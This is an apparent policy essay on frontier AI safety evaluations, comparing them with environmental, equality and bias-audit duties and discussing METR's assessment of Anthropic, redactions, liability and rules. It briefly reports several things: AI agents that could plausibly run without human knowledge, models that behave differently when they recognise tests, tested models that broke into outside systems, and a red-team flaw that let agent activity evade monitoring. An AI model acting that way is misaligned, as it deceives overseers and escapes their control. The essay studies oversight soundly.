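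METR's main estimate was that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. This estimate alone does not contradict Anthropic's, because if AI were responsible for 60% of the increase, it would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than two. METR's criticism also drew on a private version of the August report and on unpublished internal data.

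Some of that data concerned models that Anthropic had not released. Developers usually publish system cards when they release a model, so someone who read every card could still have missed the acceleration. Staff impressions would also have been a poor guide, because employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger effect than the benchmarks suggest.

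The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones.

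### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress, according to thezvi. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected its reasoning, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

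Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

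That is a reasonable argument, and it would apply to almost any good investigation of the subject. But it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it free access to their models, and it needs their permission to look inside.

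### What auditing could add

Auditors could help with different parts of this problem, depending on what they examine. A compliance audit like the one Illinois will require could have checked whether OpenAI stopped the work with Astra that broke its new security rules. Outsiders now have to trust that it did. Few companies do much of this checking even internally. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

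A compliance audit might not have caught the understatement in Anthropic's risk report, because a company can follow every procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion. In its spring review, METR went further and examined whether the evidence supported the claim, but its reviewers worked mainly from the case Anthropic had presented. The November investigation had staff inside the company who could look for evidence themselves.

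Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR such access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says one result was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. This result concerned the companies' internal use of AI, which a test of a finished product could easily miss.

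Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators, and the European AI Office is asking for proposals for similar arrangements. The time evaluators get will matter as much as their independence. Apollo had three days with Astra and could not draw firm conclusions from its results, whereas METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators alone would not solve the problem of redaction. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring developers to send the audit report to the attorney general and publish only a redacted copy. A similar rule for investigations like METR's would let at least one public official examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

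## How frontier AI evaluations resemble the older duties and how they differ

Any duty to assess raises the same four questions: who judges the work and how often, what happens if it falls short, whether the result can change the decision, and whether anyone checks the assessment against the facts. The table gives short answers for each law and case.

| Duty | Who judges, and how often | Cost of falling short | Can the result change the decision? | Who checks the facts? |
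|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental statements | Courts, for few reviews but many large projects | Redoing the work, sometimes losing the approval | Yes, though no result compels a change | Seldom anyone; judges read the record |
| British equality duty | Courts, rarely | A declaration, or starting the decision again | Yes, if officials assess early enough | Usually nobody |
| Data protection assessments | Regulators, often before launch in Ireland | In practice, a rewrite or a pause | Yes, mainly before launch | Irish officials monitor some live products |
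| Nimrod safety case | A paid adviser who had not read the reports | Nothing until the crash | Yes, but staff assumed the aircraft was safe | An inquiry, after the crash |
| New York City bias audits | City officials, mainly after complaints | Fines, but no known enforcement by 2025 | Nothing requires it to | Auditors, often with poor data |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | The attorney general, had it taken effect | Never tested | Never tested | Never tested |
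| EU platform assessments | The Commission, and a paid auditor every year | A fine, or withdrawing a feature | Yes, platforms must reduce the risks they find | The Commission, for example with test purchases |
| EU frontier model duties | The AI Office, since August 2026 | Up to 3% of turnover; no fine yet | Yes, within limits the developer sets | Developers and outside evaluators; the AI Office may |
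| State frontier AI laws | An attorney general, and in Illinois a paid auditor from 2028 | Up to $1m, or $3m for later violations in two states | Only as far as the developer's own framework says | Developers; the laws provide for no official tests |

Padded and empty assessments mostly appear in different rows. Padded, defensive documents appear where outsiders can sue and a judge can cancel the decision, as happens to American agencies and, less often, to British ones. The Nimrod safety case is an exception, because its length was due more to consultants' billing than to fear of a lawsuit. Empty assessments appear where nobody with power looked closely. On the first two questions, the state frontier AI laws are closer to New York City's bias audits than to environmental review.

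### Conditions for a ritual

In most of the hollow assessments, nobody had defined what was adequate, the assessors wanted the project to go ahead, and the reviewers read documents without examining the thing the documents described. All three conditions can occur in frontier AI. Laws and frameworks call for "appropriate" or "state of the art" testing, developers hope to sell the models they test, and most outsiders see only a system card.

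The last condition seems to do the most harm. Australian nursing-home inspectors applied broad standards consistently when they were on site, while New York City defined its impact ratio exactly and still received audits based on random numbers. Assessors with a stake in the result are hard to avoid, because the people who know a system best have usually built it. But a polished document was of little help when the judges in the Cardiff case asked for the software's error rates, or when the Commission bought toys from Temu. These cases are well known largely because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence about assessments in general. They still suggest that the AI Office's power to test a model matters more than the exact wording of the developer's duty, provided the Office uses that power.

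### Measurement in place of forecasts

An environmental statement predicts the effects of a project, such as a railway, before it is built, whereas a safety evaluation measures a model that already exists. Testers can therefore repeat the evaluation under other conditions and may get a result that nobody wanted. This lowers the risk of box-ticking. The evidence for this is fairly good, since evaluations in 2026 surprised their designers and led OpenAI to restrict a model.

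The advantage is greatest for capabilities. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a network, but they still have to forecast how many criminals will use it for that and how much damage they will do. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that relying on existing evidence leads policymakers to neglect harms that are hard to study in a laboratory. They cite a review that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. Developers have also spent a great deal of money on a model by the time it is finished, which adds to the pressure to release it.

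When an evaluation produces a number, a developer can decide in advance how to respond to it. For example, it could promise not to release a model that completes more than 40% of a set of simulated attacks until it has added safeguards. If the developer sets both the threshold and the response before it sees the score, and keeps its promise, the evaluation cannot be a ritual, because a bad score would change the decision. This difference from the older duties could reduce the risk of ritual more than any other. So far, though, the best evidence is one company's handling of one model, and most developers heavily qualify such promises.

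Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would link a model's risk to legal action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it could foreseeably cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in the near future. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Because this trigger depends on predicted harm, it would bring back some of the forecasting that a test score avoids.

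### Few developers, and few people who can sue them

American agencies complete about 12,700 environmental reviews a year, whereas only twelve developers published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A regulator with a modest staff could examine all twelve. In the earlier example of the invented firm, this would raise the share of assessments checked from 15% to 100%. Unlike many councils and small employers, frontier developers also employ people who can design a serious test.

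Companies with expertise can still treat compliance as a ritual, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Like frontier AI, that industry has few operators and many engineers. Having few companies to oversee should lower the risk if the regulator takes advantage of it, but the AI Office has had its powers for only four months, so this is mostly an expectation.

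Outsiders cannot sue a developer under the state frontier AI laws for a thin evaluation. The threat of lawsuits was the main pressure that made environmental statements longer, and without it developers are freer to promise less. The best evidence that they are promising less is *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), which compared twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%). Relocated commitments survived only in another document or among non-binding recommendations.

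Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and the years and referred only to "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also checked whether developers disclosed the changes in their own accounts of the revisions. In the eight pairs that came with an account, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, including additions. The figure falls to 30% if a general mention of the type of commitment is enough. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

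The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If those count as improvements, then improvements slightly outnumber weakenings. Zhu was the only human coder and was helped by models from Anthropic, one of the companies studied. A wish to avoid penalties under California's law cannot explain most of the loosening, which began before the law took effect. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions finished before January 2026 and 72% in later ones. Competition may have contributed, and some of the early promises may have been impractical.

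Still, this hardly looks like over-compliance. The lack of private lawsuits makes padding less likely and loose promises more likely, and the evidence for loose promises is stronger. Voluntary agreements can be looser still. A former official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the White House accord only says what companies "should" do, so no one could prove they had failed to comply.

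### Rapid releases and tests that go wrong

Developers sometimes release models within weeks of each other, while the median environmental statement took 2.2 years in 2024. Staff in a hurry may reuse the last report, as some British officials did with equality forms, and outside testers may get only a few days. The European Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if a new model is about as safe as one already assessed. When releases are frequent, each model may differ little from the last, but the small changes could add up to a large one that no outsider has tested. But a team that tests every few weeks gets plenty of practice and can compare models on the same test. Speed probably raises the risk overall, though the evidence so far is a handful of examples.

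A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a river's flow doesn't change because a surveyor is measuring it. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel scandal, which *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of gaming a rule. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made cars run cleaner during them, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Even a diligent developer may therefore get a result that reveals little about how the model behaves outside the test. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests, but much weaker evidence about how far this changes their behaviour.

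Testing can also do harm. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing broke into other organisations' systems. A company that has to pay for such damage has a reason to contain its tests better, but it could also stop testing the most dangerous abilities. A test's findings can create a separate legal risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that a court can demand an evaluator's records, as happened when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that as long as outside assessments are voluntary, only developers that invite scrutiny take on this risk.

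Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces liability. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator is run can protect it in court and make insurance easier to get. They also note that following common practice is not always a defence. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat owner was liable for not having a working radio receiver, even though it was common not to have one.

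Both arguments can be right. Good records help a developer that found little or acted on what it found, and hurt one that found a danger and released the model anyway. A developer doesn't know before testing which position it will be in, so its lawyers may prefer tests that the model is likely to pass. Fear of liability could therefore turn testing into a formality, though for frontier developers this is still a prediction. The closest evidence comes from the New York employers that paid for bias audits and then did not publish them. A compulsory test would give developers much less choice about what to find out.

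### What a missed danger costs

An unnecessary test may delay a developer by a week, whereas a missed danger could kill many people. Some over-compliance is therefore reasonable in frontier AI, as long as the extra effort goes into inquiry. But high stakes do not make developers test properly if other people would bear most of the loss.

Suppose a test delays a release by a week, which costs the developer $20 million, and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cause $100 billion of damage. On average the test prevents $100 million of damage, five times its cost. But a developer with $10 billion in assets cannot pay more than that for the damage, so the test saves it only $10 million on average, half of what the test costs. A developer that cares only about money will therefore skip the test.

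Nuclear operators could also cause more damage than they can pay for. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an American nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest similarly limiting an AI developer's liability if a federal body certifies its safety practices. That could encourage companies to seek certification, but if certification were based on paperwork, a company could gain this protection without making its systems safer.

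Experience may not correct the problem either. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before its 1986 disaster, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. High stakes make box-ticking more dangerous but do little to prevent it when disasters are rare. This argument rests on economic reasoning and the history of other industries, since AI has not yet caused a disaster of that size.

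### Rules or principles

A principle might say that frontier AI must be "safe and secure", while a rule might name the test a developer must run. Schuett and colleagues explain that rules give companies more certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes or exploit loopholes. Principles adapt better to new technology but are harder to enforce, and companies may do too much or too little depending on how much risk they are willing to take.

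For now, they recommend keeping evaluation duties fairly abstract, because the science is young and a developer's staff usually know best how to draw out their own model's full abilities. But they also want regulators and third parties to watch developers closely, and governments to build their own expertise urgently. As knowledge improves, the requirements should become more specific.

Lawmakers have found the first part of this advice easier to follow than the rest. California relies on developers' own frameworks without giving an agency the power to test models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules, but the final law does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's technology department can recommend changes, but the legislature has to make them. The EU comes closer to following all of the advice because the AI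 Office can inspect and test models.

Regulation can move from rules to principles as well as from principles to rules. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which operators found burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. The regulators moved towards principles from the 1990s. However, they initially knew more than the industry they regulated, whereas most AI regulators know less.

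The advice rests partly on Schuett and colleagues' doubt that governments could specify good evaluation methods. That doubt looks less justified than it did in 2024, because Britain's AI Security Institute has since found behaviour that OpenAI's own test missed, which shows that public testers can evaluate these models. But even their hardest tests may be useful for only one generation of models, so a statute that named a specific test could soon be out of date.

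A law would do better to regulate what stays the same from one model to the next and leave the choice of test open. It could require each developer to record its pass mark and its planned response before it runs a test. It could also guarantee outside evaluators a minimum number of weeks and give the regulator samples from every test. Someone would still have to judge whether the developer had chosen a weak test or an easy pass mark, but the developer could no longer change either one after seeing the score.

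Zhu proposes another rule of this kind that would require developers to list every substantive change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. California and the European Code both require developers to explain their revisions, but a general explanation can satisfy either requirement. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, so the idea is practical. It did not publish one for the largest revision, which is a good argument for making the practice compulsory. Zhu acknowledges that a developer could comply in form alone, by marking every edit without pointing out the important ones.

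### The record of other remedies

A statutory code could give developers more certainty than a bare principle. Britain never adopted the code that Onora O'Neill wanted for equality assessments, so the European Code of Practice is the closest test of the idea. Most large Western developers accepted its common steps and deadlines, which is an improvement on each company choosing its own, but it is too early to say whether the Code has improved their evaluations. The main objection to a code, which Edelman's work suggests, is that officials may come to treat the prescribed documents as proof of good conduct.

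Page limits have been less useful because American agencies can move material into appendices. A page limit on system cards could do more harm than good, because excessive length is not their main problem and a developer could use the limit as an excuse to leave out a bad result.

Judicial deference, as in *Seven County*, may reduce padding in impact assessments, but it risks weaker inquiry. No court routinely reviews whether a frontier developer's evaluations are adequate, so there is little pressure from courts for deference to reduce. The AI Office could also weaken inquiry if it accepted any analysis that looked reasonable, as Britain's data protection regulator did with Snap.

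More evidence supports money and enforcement. In Meers's experiment, both made civil servants less likely to expect box-ticking, though the experiment measured expectations rather than conduct. New York City will provide a better test as its consumer department hires more staff and investigates more aggressively. If officials check only documents, developers may improve the documents without improving the tests. Officials also need the skill and authority to examine the model.

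Paid auditors have a poor record. The Nimrod's adviser signed off work without reading it, and some auditors approved hiring tools with little data. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, raised a similar concern about AI evaluators in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She pointed out that they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

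Some safeguards would help. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to notify it within 72 hours of any imminent risk of the most serious kinds. A client could not then keep the worst findings private, though an evaluator who depended on the client for income might still hesitate to call a risk imminent.

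Good access can make outside scrutiny far more valuable. In March 2026 an employee of METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring of AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw that METR found. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a reviewer with only a system card would probably have missed it.

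Charnock and colleagues want this kind of assessment to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months. They also suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company hide a bad result, as some New York employers did. An evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer withdrew.

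Tests by public bodies have the best record of these remedies. Britain's institute corrected a misleadingly favourable result, the Commission bought products and found what Temu's assessment had missed, and Irish officials found a fault in a live chatbot. These officials do not rely on a developer for their income, and they can check the product themselves.

Government evaluators depend on politicians. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American government's testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is 2% of the revenue at which California's main duties apply to a developer. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House.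 Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer connection could bring it more money and influence.

Another objection is that fixed tests encourage developers to train models to pass them. A model could learn the answers to a published set of questions, or learn to behave well in one familiar situation, without becoming any safer. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping the questions secret and changing them often, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the test is any good. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises a federal pre-release testing scheme because the White House intends to keep the whole framework secret. She recommends following the example of American export controls, under which the government has published the technical thresholds that trigger a review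 while keeping its methods classified. A public tester could go further and publish each test after retiring it.

A compulsory test also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the government misses it. In November 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government did not finish in time. If the agency had too few testers, developers could wait out the deadline and release models without a finished review. Requiring them to wait until the review was finished would instead let an understaffed agency block a safe model indefinitely. Either rule would work better with enough testers,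 which the government should be able to afford because there are so few developers to examine.
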